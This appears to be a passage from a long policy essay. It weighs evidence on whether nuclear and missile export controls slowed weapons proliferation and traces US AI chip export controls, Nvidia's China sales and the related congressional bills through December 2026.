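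Wassenaar suffered most because its lists cover the fastest-moving technology. Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technology. When the Netherlands planned to propose controls on equipment for making advanced chips, its trade minister expected Russia to block those too. In the same year the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with Russia's consent, added three heavy-water production processes to its trigger list. This suggests that rivals can agree more easily on goods tied to nuclear weapons than on technology that might strengthen each other's armies. The contrast is only partial because the nuclear changes were small and Russia has vetoed other new entries in that group.

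WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes talks about a "Wassenaar minus one", in which American and European officials debated whether to respond to Russia's obstruction by excluding it or by carrying on without it. Russia remained a member, and in November 2025 The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) reported that Russia was holding up another applicant, Montenegro.

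Like-minded countries copied the blocked proposals into their own laws instead of expelling Russia. Spain, Britain, Canada and others restricted certain quantum computers and related equipment. In September 2024 the United States adopted controls on quantum, chip-making and other technologies and waived many licence requirements for countries with equivalent rules. The waiver rewards those countries much as membership in a formal regime would. The EU added similar items to its common list in November 2025. SIPRI's review of 2025, published in 2026, found that a growing number of states were taking this approach.

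These parallel controls avoid the Russian veto but lack some of what a regime provides. No common rule requires the participating governments to consult each other about refusals, and countries outside the discussions have less reason to follow the result. The coalition's membership resembles CoCom's more than Wassenaar's, and China and Russia can plausibly regard themselves as the targets even where the rules formally apply to every destination.

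The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions at a modest level, though Russia can block any addition to its lists. In December 2025 it announced updated entries for lasers, cameras and seabed survey equipment, and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. Its next annual meeting was due in Vienna in December 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary year.

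## Whether the controls slowed the spread of weapons

Export controls can stop a weapons programme, delay it or make it more expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment told Congress in 1994 that they were unlikely to stop a determined country in the long run, but could raise the cost and difficulty of building weapons, which would give diplomacy and other measures more time to work. By that standard, delaying a missile by ten years can count as a success if the time is used well.

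### Why the effect is hard to measure

Forecasts from the 1960s give a rough idea of how far people expected nuclear weapons to spread. In 1963 John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more countries might get them within a decade, while the Pentagon predicted eight more, for a total of twelve. Knox and Squassoni (2021), who cite both forecasts, count only nine nuclear-armed countries today. But the forecasters may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb. The Pentagon listed reasons a country might hold back, including the expense and the lack of a military need.

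The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because other pressures grew at the same time, and a government that gives up on nuclear weapons early leaves little evidence of why. Dalton (2026), writing in The Washington Quarterly, calls the efforts to limit nuclear weapons "remarkably effective", but he credits international institutions, American alliances and domestic laws together. Italy and Sweden considered building nuclear weapons and decided against it. Both had advanced industries, so a refusal to sell them equipment is unlikely to have been the main reason.

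Delay is hard to measure because an analyst has to know how long a weapons programme would have taken without the controls. The political scientist Sagan calls the question of how quickly a government could build a bomb "poorly understood". Suppliers are also strictest with the countries that worry them most, so a simple comparison might show that countries under strict controls build more weapons, even if the controls slow all of them down.

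### Missile programmes that ended

The best evidence that missile controls worked comes from Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which gave up their programmes in the early 1990s and then joined the missile regime.

Argentina's Condor II was to have a range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres. Argentina said the rocket would launch satellites, but in July 1988 American intelligence reported that the real goal was to provide Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. The Missile Technology Control Regime was then a year old, but companies in several member countries were still supplying the project, as were companies in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined.

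The members discussed the Condor at their first policy meeting, in Rome that September. Washington pressed Italy and West Germany to enforce their export laws, and by January 1993 Sweden and Switzerland had joined the regime. Argentina announced the end of the project in 1990. Bowen attributes this largely to the embargo and American diplomatic pressure. The embargo made the unfinished rocket more expensive when the government had little money after the hyperinflation of 1989 and the new president, Carlos Menem, wanted better relations with Washington.

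Brazil had turned civilian rocket technology into military missiles and had sold weapons to Iran and Iraq. By Bowen's account, the embargo nearly halted work on Brazil's satellite launcher, the VLS, although Brazil reportedly obtained some guidance technology on the black market. In 1993 the Clinton administration offered to let such countries join the regime, keep their space rockets and become eligible to buy foreign parts for them if they gave up their long-range military missiles. Brazil accepted and joined in 1995. The VLS still failed in 1997 and 1999, and in 2003 one exploded on the ground and killed 21 people, so the embargo had evidently not been the program's only problem.

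South Africa had worked on its rocket with Israel, which ended the cooperation under American pressure. Washington also told the South Africans that they could never make money launching satellites. The Pentagon had commissioned a RAND report that used Brazil to show how poor the economics of such launches were, and the same argument helped persuade Taiwan and South Korea to suspend their space rocket programmes. South Africa ended its programme about two years before it joined the regime in 1995. It cited the poor economics and the access to technology that membership promised. It had already dismantled its nuclear weapons, so it no longer needed a missile to carry them.

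All three countries depended on foreign technology and wanted something the United States could offer. Karako's CSIS brief also lists Iraq among the programmes that the regime helped to stem or roll back. Iraq is a poor example, because a war and the UN inspectors who followed it were mainly responsible for curbing its programme.

### North Korea and Iran

By early 1993, Bowen writes, North Korea was the only country still willing to export complete missiles that exceeded the regime's limits. This was a significant change, since the Soviet Union had sold Scuds throughout the Middle East and China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometres. But buyers needed only one supplier, and North Korea sold Iran and Syria both Scuds and the equipment to make them. American sanctions had little effect because North Korea was already under a comprehensive embargo and needed the income.

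Iran also got help from Russia and China. In January 1997 reports emerged that Iran had received parts and plans for the SS-4, a Soviet missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres. Ellis (2001) judged in *Beyond Nonproliferation* that the usual tools left such suppliers largely unaffected, though they sometimes slowed a programme or made it more expensive.

North Korea's progress shows how hard it is to judge whether the controls delayed a weapons program. In 1997 Bowen expected the country to struggle with multi-stage rockets, long-range guidance and heat shields for warheads. North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998, but did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017.

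In 1995, American intelligence formally predicted that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would get a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states within 15 years, partly because the missile regime was a "substantial barrier". An independent panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, objected that the prediction put "too much of a burden" on a voluntary arrangement. The prediction proved right, but North Korea's poverty could explain the result as well as the controls could.

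Bowen concludes that the regime slowed the spread of missiles "dramatically" in its first decade, but his evidence supports a more modest claim. He reports that missile technology kept spreading quickly between 1989 and 1993 and lists eight countries that the controls failed to stop, including India, Israel and Pakistan. India and Israel had acquired Western technology before the regime existed and then learned to make much of what it denied them. Bowen still thinks India would have progressed much further without the embargo, which is plausible but impossible to check.

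### What foreign help did for nuclear programmes

Scholars of nuclear weapons have used statistics to study many cases together. They mostly study foreign help, reasoning that if help makes a country much more likely to build a bomb, refusing it should make that less likely.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) recorded which countries received "sensitive" nuclear help between 1945 and 2000. He counted help with designing or building a weapon, significant amounts of bomb-grade material, and help with enrichment or reprocessing plants, but not ordinary reactors. Twelve countries qualified. He treated the Khan network's sales as aid from the Pakistani state.

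| First help | Recipient | Supplier | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | China | Soviet Union | Yes |
| 1959 | Israel | France | Yes |
| 1971 | Japan | France | No |
| 1974 | Pakistan | France, China | Yes |
| 1975 | Taiwan | France | No |
| 1976 | Iraq | Italy | No |
| 1979 | Brazil | West Germany | No |
| 1980 | Egypt | France | No |
| 1984 | Iran | China, Pakistan | No |
| 1986 | Algeria | China | No |
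| 1997 | Libya | Pakistan | No |
| 1997 | North Korea | Pakistan | Yes, after the study period |

Three of the twelve countries had nuclear weapons by 2000, as did six of the well over a hundred other countries.

Countries that received help might differ from others in ways that matter more than the help itself, so Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country without nuclear weapons gets them in a given year. The model accounted for each country's wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, form of government and openness to trade. The estimated coefficient for help was 2.093, which means that help multiplied the yearly chance by e<sup>2.093</sup>, or about eight. With a standard error of 0.641, the data are compatible with anything from about twice to 28 times the chance.

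He then looked only at the 18 countries that had pursued nuclear weapons. Help still made success more than four times as likely. Another test that paired each recipient with a similar country that had received no help gave a larger effect than the main estimate.

The results depend on very few countries. Dropping any one of China, Israel or Pakistan from the data did not change the finding, but dropping any two made it statistically insignificant. Governments also choose whom to help, and Kroenig's other research found that they tend to help countries with which they share an enemy. Those countries may be unusually determined to get a bomb, and his model can adjust for a rivalry but not for determination. An advanced industrial base mattered even more than help, multiplying the chance of getting a bomb by about 31, and suppliers cannot take away industry that a country already has.

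The table also suggests that export controls curbed exports from the early suppliers, though the model did not test this. France, Italy and West Germany account for most of the new cases up to 1980. Every later recipient got its help from China or Pakistan, neither of which belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the time. The timing fits the group's 1978 promise to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, although American pressure on individual sales also contributed.

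### Whether reactor sales are dangerous

The nuclear rules allow the sale of reactors under inspection but discourage the sale of enrichment plants. Fuhrmann (2009) challenged this distinction in *Spreading Temptation*. He collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving even peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a military threat. The finding applied to research reactors and to the training of scientists.

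In Kroenig's data, by contrast, countries that received help building reactors appeared less likely to get the bomb, and in some versions of the model the difference was statistically significant. He suggests that countries may have accepted the NPT's bargain, giving up weapons in return for civil technology.

A later study by Nicholas Miller, summarised in *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), also found the danger overstated. More than 15 countries have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened in the 1950s, but only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan did so after starting a nuclear energy programme. The journal article *Supply to Deny* adds that research on the risks of nuclear assistance has overshadowed how supplying technology helped to prevent proliferation. A supplier can attach conditions to a reactor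 and threaten to withhold its fuel.

The scholars disagree partly because they studied different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, some of which led to little trade, while Miller looked at power programmes. If Fuhrmann is right, the narrow rules let too much through. Kroenig's and Miller's findings better support the limits that suppliers set.

### Kemp's case that the technology is no longer a barrier

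Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that export controls can no longer keep a country from enriching uranium. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and he contends that nearly every country could now build it without foreign help or any material that suppliers could control. The machines needed to make it were once state of the art, but ordinary factories have long had better ones.

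Kemp, a former science adviser at the State Department, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He found that 14 countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He concludes that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should focus on why countries want the bomb.

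American officials had worried about this early on. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a study in which the contractor Union Carbide concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need foreign help to do so quickly. Controls might therefore still delay such a country, even if Kemp is right that they cannot prevent it from succeeding.

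The choices of countries that wanted weapons also count against the strongest version of Kemp's argument. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all imported centrifuge designs or parts. They evidently expected foreign technology to save them time or trouble, though they may have imported it only because someone was willing to sell.

### Hymans's case that bad management caused the delay

Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that weapons programmes have become slower. They should have become faster if the technology has become easier. Of the 17 dedicated weapons projects he counted, all seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote, and those three took about 17 years on average.

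Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to how governments treated their scientists rather than to controls, although it began just as the NPT and the first export guidelines took effect. The early projects mostly belonged to countries with strong institutions, where engineers could work to professional standards. Many later ones belonged to dictators who interfered, played favourites and punished bad news. Hymans accepts that controls have had some effect in recent years.

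In a 2012 interview with *The Diplomat*, Jacques E. C. Hymans compared China and Iraq. China protected its nuclear scientists from politics until the Cultural Revolution, and they succeeded. Saddam Hussein's scientists feared for their positions and split into factions that cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it. Iraq often got around the controls but still had no bomb after a decade.

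Hymans also argues that a badly run programme gains little from foreign help, and that contact with foreigners can even weaken it. Yugoslavia's scientists had formed ties with colleagues abroad through Western civil nuclear programmes, and their reluctance to risk those ties by working on a bomb helped to defeat Tito's plans. On this view, controls that obstruct ordinary scientific exchange could make proliferation more likely.

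His averages call for some caution because the later one comes from just three countries. South Africa took about five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. South Africa supports his argument, since it had capable institutions and finished quickly despite growing isolation. But the worst-managed countries were often the ones that suppliers were most anxious to refuse, and 17 projects are too few to separate the effects of poor management from those of suppliers' refusals.

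North Korea has also made more progress than he expected. In 2012 he called its nuclear capacity "measly", but the country has since carried out four more nuclear tests, including a very powerful one in 2017. Poor management delayed its arsenal for a long time but did not prevent it.

### What would happen without controls

Nobody has tried abolishing the nuclear controls, but each argument implies a prediction.

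| Scholar | Main obstacle to a bomb | Likely effect of lifting controls |
|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | Access to sensitive technology, and industrial capacity | More nuclear-armed countries, if suppliers then sold enrichment and reprocessing plants |
| Fuhrmann | Nuclear knowledge, including civil knowledge | More weapons programmes, mainly in threatened countries, even if they bought only reactors and training |
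| Kemp | Lack of a motive | Little change in which countries get the bomb |
| Hymans | Poor management | Faster progress in well-run countries, but little in badly run ones |

Kemp and Hymans reach different conclusions, but both think that some countries have not known how to run a research programme. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a country still needs this knowledge, and that Libya and possibly Iraq lacked it. He thinks the problem is limited to a small number of countries, while Hymans thinks it has affected most countries that have tried to build a bomb since 1970.

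Kemp also concedes that technical barriers can make weak institutions weaker. An engineer who cannot buy a reliable part has to improvise, which is harder in a badly managed laboratory. If so, controls work best against countries that can use foreign technology but cannot easily replace it. Pakistan seems to have been one, since Chinese technicians stayed until its enrichment plant was working. Libya was too disorganised to benefit much from the centrifuges and weapon design it obtained.

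There is fairly good evidence that controls delay weapons programmes and make them more expensive, but only weak evidence that they stop programmes on their own. Controls can also make programmes easier to detect, a benefit that none of these estimates measure. When a buyer has to use front companies and smugglers, intelligence agencies have more chances to notice it, which is useful because centrifuge plants are so hard to find.

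### Whether denial created new suppliers

Critics say that refusing to sell can make matters worse in the long run, because a country that cannot buy a weapon may learn to make it and then sell it to others. Karako makes this argument about drones, and he points to Iran and North Korea, once targets of the controls, as countries that became exporters themselves. Braun and Chyba describe "rings" of countries that secretly trade weapons technology among themselves, outside the reach of the traditional suppliers.

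India's space programme gives the charge some support. After Russia agreed in 1993 not to hand over the technology for cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold fuel, India developed its own. It first flew one successfully in 2014, so the refusal caused a long delay but also led India to build an independent industry. The security benefit was doubtful, because such engines are badly suited to missiles that must launch at short notice.

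However, many of the new suppliers learned from technology they had been sold, rather than by developing their own after being refused it. According to Kroenig, the Soviet Union helped China, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea's missile industry reportedly began in the same way, when its engineers copied Soviet Scuds obtained from Egypt. Stopping one of the early transfers might have prevented several later ones.

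The controls also removed some likely exporters from the market. The Condor project would have made Argentina a major missile supplier to the Middle East, and RAND had warned that countries like Brazil might sell rocket technology abroad to recover their development costs. But Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the regime and accepted its export rules. The charge that controls create new exporters is strongest for products that many armed forces want for ordinary use, because a refused buyer that makes its own can expect to find customers. It is weaker for enrichment plants and long-range missiles, which have far fewer legitimate buyers.

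### Political support without proof

American politicians strengthened the controls without waiting for proof that they worked. They did so mostly after failures, such as India's test, the Condor project and the discovery of Khan's network. In each case, supporters concluded that the rules had been too weak.

Congressional criticism of the missile regime followed the same pattern. In 1993 Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat, attacked Clinton's offer of space technology to new members because they thought it would undermine the controls. Republicans who challenged the 1995 intelligence forecast wanted to build missile defences because they doubted that the country could rely on export controls alone.

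Officials could also point to Argentina, Brazil and South Africa as successes, which helped maintain support from both parties. But the parties had agreed on the controls before those countries gave up their weapons programs, and they continued to agree as North Korea and Iran advanced theirs. Supporters could treat a decade with little spread as a sign that the controls worked and a new missile as a reason to tighten them, so hardly any result would have changed their minds.

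Politicians kept the weapons controls without carefully measuring their effect, though they were less patient with costlier restrictions such as the grain embargo. In 1994, almost two decades after the nuclear suppliers first met in London, the Office of Technology Assessment was still suggesting that the government collect better data on how well its controls worked.

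## How chip controls have fared under two administrations

In October 2022 Joe Biden's administration invoked the 2018 Act to stop China buying the chips used to train the most advanced AI systems. These controls tested agreement between the parties more than most weapons controls had, because the target was a powerful rival and the main seller, the American chip designer Nvidia, was becoming one of the world's most valuable companies.

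### How the performance threshold works

The rules cover AI chips, the memory that supplies them with data, and the equipment for making both. An AI chip performs huge numbers of calculations at once, and a developer may link tens of thousands of chips to train one system. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and deliver data fast enough to keep it running. The equipment includes machines that print circuits on silicon, a market that the Dutch company ASML dominates. Officials restrict the equipment because China could otherwise use it to make the chips that American companies may not sell to China.

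To decide which AI chips need a licence, officials calculate a score by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. The limit in October 2022 was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but needed no licence because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

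In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test, so the A800 was now over the limit. It also began to measure density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because a buyer could otherwise combine several small chips to match a large one. And it required licences for exports to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell below the lowest limits. It had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, while the limits were a score of 2,400 or, for chips with a density of at least 3.2, a score of 1,600. The H20 was poor at training AI systems, but it was good at running them because its memory was faster than that of the much more powerful H100.

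| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | No licence needed until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200, of the Blackwell generation | 36,000 | Not allowed |

The score is a poor guide to whether a chip will end up in a weapon. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile in August 2026. This small computer module is too weak to count as an advanced AI chip. American law bars its export to Russia for military use, but Nvidia said buyers could find it on resale markets. Like the computer limits of the 1990s, the score measures general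 computing power, which an army, a hospital or a search engine can use.

### The aims of Biden's rules

The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rule by saying that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve military planning and to commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described a wider aim. He said the United States had once tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Although Sullivan applied this aim to only a few technologies, it is closer to economic warfare than to a strategic embargo such as denying chips to weapons designers.

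On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department added high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls, and put 140 more companies and other organisations on a list of restricted buyers. The department wanted to slow China's production of advanced chips for weapons and for AI with military uses. Japan and the Netherlands had adopted their own equipment controls, so it exempted them from a new rule that applied American restrictions to foreign-made tools.

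A week before Biden left office in January 2025, his administration issued a worldwide framework for controlling exports of chips and some AI models. It sorted countries into three tiers. Companies could sell chips freely to 18 close allies and partners, while existing bans stayed in place for China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. The middle tier, about 120 countries, faced a limit on the total performance score of the chips they could import, generally 790 million points over three years. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. The stated aim was to keep the most powerful AI systems in the United States and allied countries while letting the rest of the world buy enough chips for ordinary use.

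The framework put friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland in the middle tier. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. It said that the framework burdened American companies and that Biden had offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The framework restricted more countries than any earlier chip rule, and it was the only chip rule that the new administration promptly abandoned.

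### Trump's deals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China, because they might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the company announced that the government would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. None of these terms reduced the risk, cited in April, that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

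George H. W. Bush had also bargained when he lifted missile sanctions on Chinese companies, but he wanted restraint in missile sales in return, whereas a supply of magnets has nothing to do with how China uses a chip.

Trump made a larger concession after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. He called the payment a tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government could tax the chips as imports because they would pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

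Under a Commerce Department rule of January 2026, officials would consider export licences case by case for chips with a score below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not Blackwell. Exporters had to show, among other things, that American buyers would still have enough chips.

Trump said that allowing H200 sales to China would protect national security, create jobs and keep America's lead in AI. His supporters argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which could use the revenue to catch up. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long made much the same argument. Opponents replied that the H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 and that China could not yet make enough good chips of its own. Both sides said they were defending America's lead, a goal broad enough to justify either policy.

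Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that officials granted licences in May, but that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. By early December Nvidia had stopped selling the chip under these licences, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

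Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, who both sit on the Banking Committee, were more worried about what officials had approved. IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports their allegation that the licences covered hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them for companies with reported links to the Chinese military. Nvidia has said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips. A licence allows a sale but does not show that one took place, so the low sales figures do not show whether officials were too lenient.

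### Smuggled and rented chips

On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed a case against a chip-smuggling ring. Prosecutors said the ring had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A Texas businessman and his firm had already pleaded guilty.

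A bigger scandal followed in 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's products. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The company denies wrongdoing.

A Chinese company can also get around the controls by renting computing time in a foreign data centre. If the data centre is in Malaysia, the chips stay there and the user in Shanghai receives only the results. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained in December 2026 of reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

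### Four bills to take decisions away from the president

Banks and Warren sponsored the GAIN AI Act in 2025. It would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, which passed 77 to 20 that October, but negotiators cut it from the final text in December. The Business Times says that Nvidia led the lobbying against it with the White House's support. The bill had a commercial as well as a military purpose, since it would have helped American companies that were short of chips, and Microsoft supported it.

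In 2026 sponsors from both parties brought forward three more bills. The table describes them largely as they stood in early December.

| Bill | What it would do | Prominent supporters |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, require licences for remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Republicans Jim Banks and Dave McCormick; Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer |
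| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad, and make exporters report diversion or tampering | Republican Tom Cotton; Democrats Warren and Schumer |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment, and apply American rules to their companies if they do not act within 150 days | Republicans Pete Ricketts, Jim Risch and Michael Baumgartner; Democrats Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim |

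The 30-day window would give Congress less power than it seems to, because the president could veto any measure blocking a licence. The ban on Blackwell sales would be stronger, because it would apply without another vote.

Industry groups objected most to the Chip Security Act. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, led a letter warning congressional leaders that tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products. This worry has some basis. In July 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, and cited American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia has since accepted some tracking. On 30 November 2026 it announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use software that can track the chips for American audits, Faisal reports.

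The MATCH Act would apply American rules to foreign companies, the same problem that divided the allies in the 1982 pipeline dispute. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. Negotiators softened the bill before adding it to the defence package. A stricter version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one would let it do so with American permission. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, said the bill would still stop exports to China of several advanced tools that it can buy now, if those tools use American technology (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

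### How the Nvidia inquiry changed the politics

The bills had support before the scandal. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. By mid-July sponsors were trying to add all three bills to the defence bill, and Beijing was protesting (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, agreed to include Cotton's bill in a large package of amendments, but the defence bill was stuck until after the November elections.

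Democrats used the delay to attack Trump. During Xi's visit to Washington that month, Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to negotiate away export controls. The White House answered that Biden had let critical technology flow abroad and that Trump's controls were the most rigorous in modern history. Each party accused the other of being too lenient, and neither argued for letting China have the best chips.

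In November, reports emerged that Jensen Huang had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's board opened an investigation on 8 November, and Jensen Huang resigned and returned as chief executive within the month. He said he had not known of any suspicion of espionage, and Trump said he believed him. IANS noted on 11 November that no finding had established that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that Nvidia had lost secrets.

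By 24 November, Talking Points Memo wrote that a bill might attract a veto-proof majority. Republican Senator Kevin Cramer expected Warren and several Republicans on the Banking Committee to keep up the pressure even if other Republicans lost interest at Trump's urging.

House investigators questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and two days later he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the rules. Republicans questioned his judgement and credibility as sharply as Democrats did. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he did not agree to appear on 17 December.

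The opening statements in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) show how much the two parties agreed on. Scott said, "We are of one mind when it comes to US national security." Warren said she had not met a single American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. But they stressed different dangers. Scott talked about winning a global race to control machine intelligence, while Warren focused on the Chinese military and Nvidia's profits. A senator could support the bills for either reason.

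The inquiry mattered mainly because it helped persuade Scott. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that he first signalled his support for the bills on the day of the hearing. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. Without it, the chip bills might have stalled as the general export bill of 1999 did.

### How far the bills had got by 9 December 2026

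House Republicans released the final text of the defence bill on 8 December, with all three chip measures in it. Neither chamber had yet voted on it, but Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week. For the measures to become law, both chambers would have to pass the same text, and then Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Trump vetoed an earlier defence bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode him.

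A large vote for the package would be weak evidence of support for chip controls, because the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains laws on water projects and forests and would ban Chinese vehicles from the American market. A vote against it could be just as hard to interpret. The House passed an earlier version in July by only 216 to 212, largely along party lines, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). The committee vote of 42 to 0 is better evidence, because members were voting on the tracking bill alone.

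### Which part has lasted

The basic restriction has survived a change of party. Biden and Trump both refused to let China buy the most powerful American chips, and both kept controls on chipmaking equipment. The rules for less powerful chips have been less stable. Biden tightened them almost every year. Trump banned the H20, allowed it three months later, and then opened the way to sales of a much stronger chip. His officials treated access to some chips as something to trade, which no administration has openly done with centrifuges.

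Agreement in Congress has been steadier. Banks and Warren worked together against chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026, although the president favoured some of those sales. As with the Iran bills of the 1990s, the main conflict was between Congress and the White House. This time, though, many members of the president's own party opposed him while he was defending a particular company. Still, in its first test, in 2025, the agreement was not enough to save the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators dropped. Democrats have also not had to choose between these bills and a president of their own party who wanted a deal with Beijing.

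The Blackwell ban would also cost less than the size of the industry suggests, because the administration already refuses those sales and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The ban would mostly prevent a future concession. If the defence bill became law in December 2026, the ban's minimum period would end in mid-2028, when Trump would still be president and Blackwell would no longer be Nvidia's newest chip. Much of the cost of the MATCH Act would fall on Dutch and Japanese companies.

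## Which features of weapons controls carry over to chips and AI models

The chip rules use the same tools as the weapons controls, but the conditions that made those tools workable for weapons only partly hold for chips. The table compares the controls on nuclear goods, missiles and AI chips with the brief American attempts to restrict AI models.

| Feature | Nuclear goods | Missiles | AI chips | AI models |
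|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical line | Clear for purpose-built equipment, less so for machine tools | 500 kilograms carried 300 kilometres | Exact score, but a poor guide to military use | No agreed measure of danger |
| How fast the line ages | Slowly | Slowly, except for drones | Within a year or two | Within months |
| Trade at stake | Large, but with few refusals | Small, except for drones | Very large | Very large |
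| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each dual-use item | Regime members and several outsiders | 1 to 3 companies at many production steps | A few leading developers, mostly American and Chinese |
| Foreign availability | Low for enrichment plants, high for ordinary machine tools | Low for long-range missiles, high for drones | Weaker Chinese chips in limited numbers | High, because some developers publish their models |
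| Named rival | None | None | Mainly China | None in 2026, when the order covered all foreigners |
| Checking use | Inspectors can measure nuclear material | No inspections, but test flights are visible | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not | Possible on the developer's servers, but not for downloaded copies |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the supplier figures for nuclear goods and chips. These figures are the strongest argument that chip controls can work, because a handful of companies is easier to coordinate than dozens.

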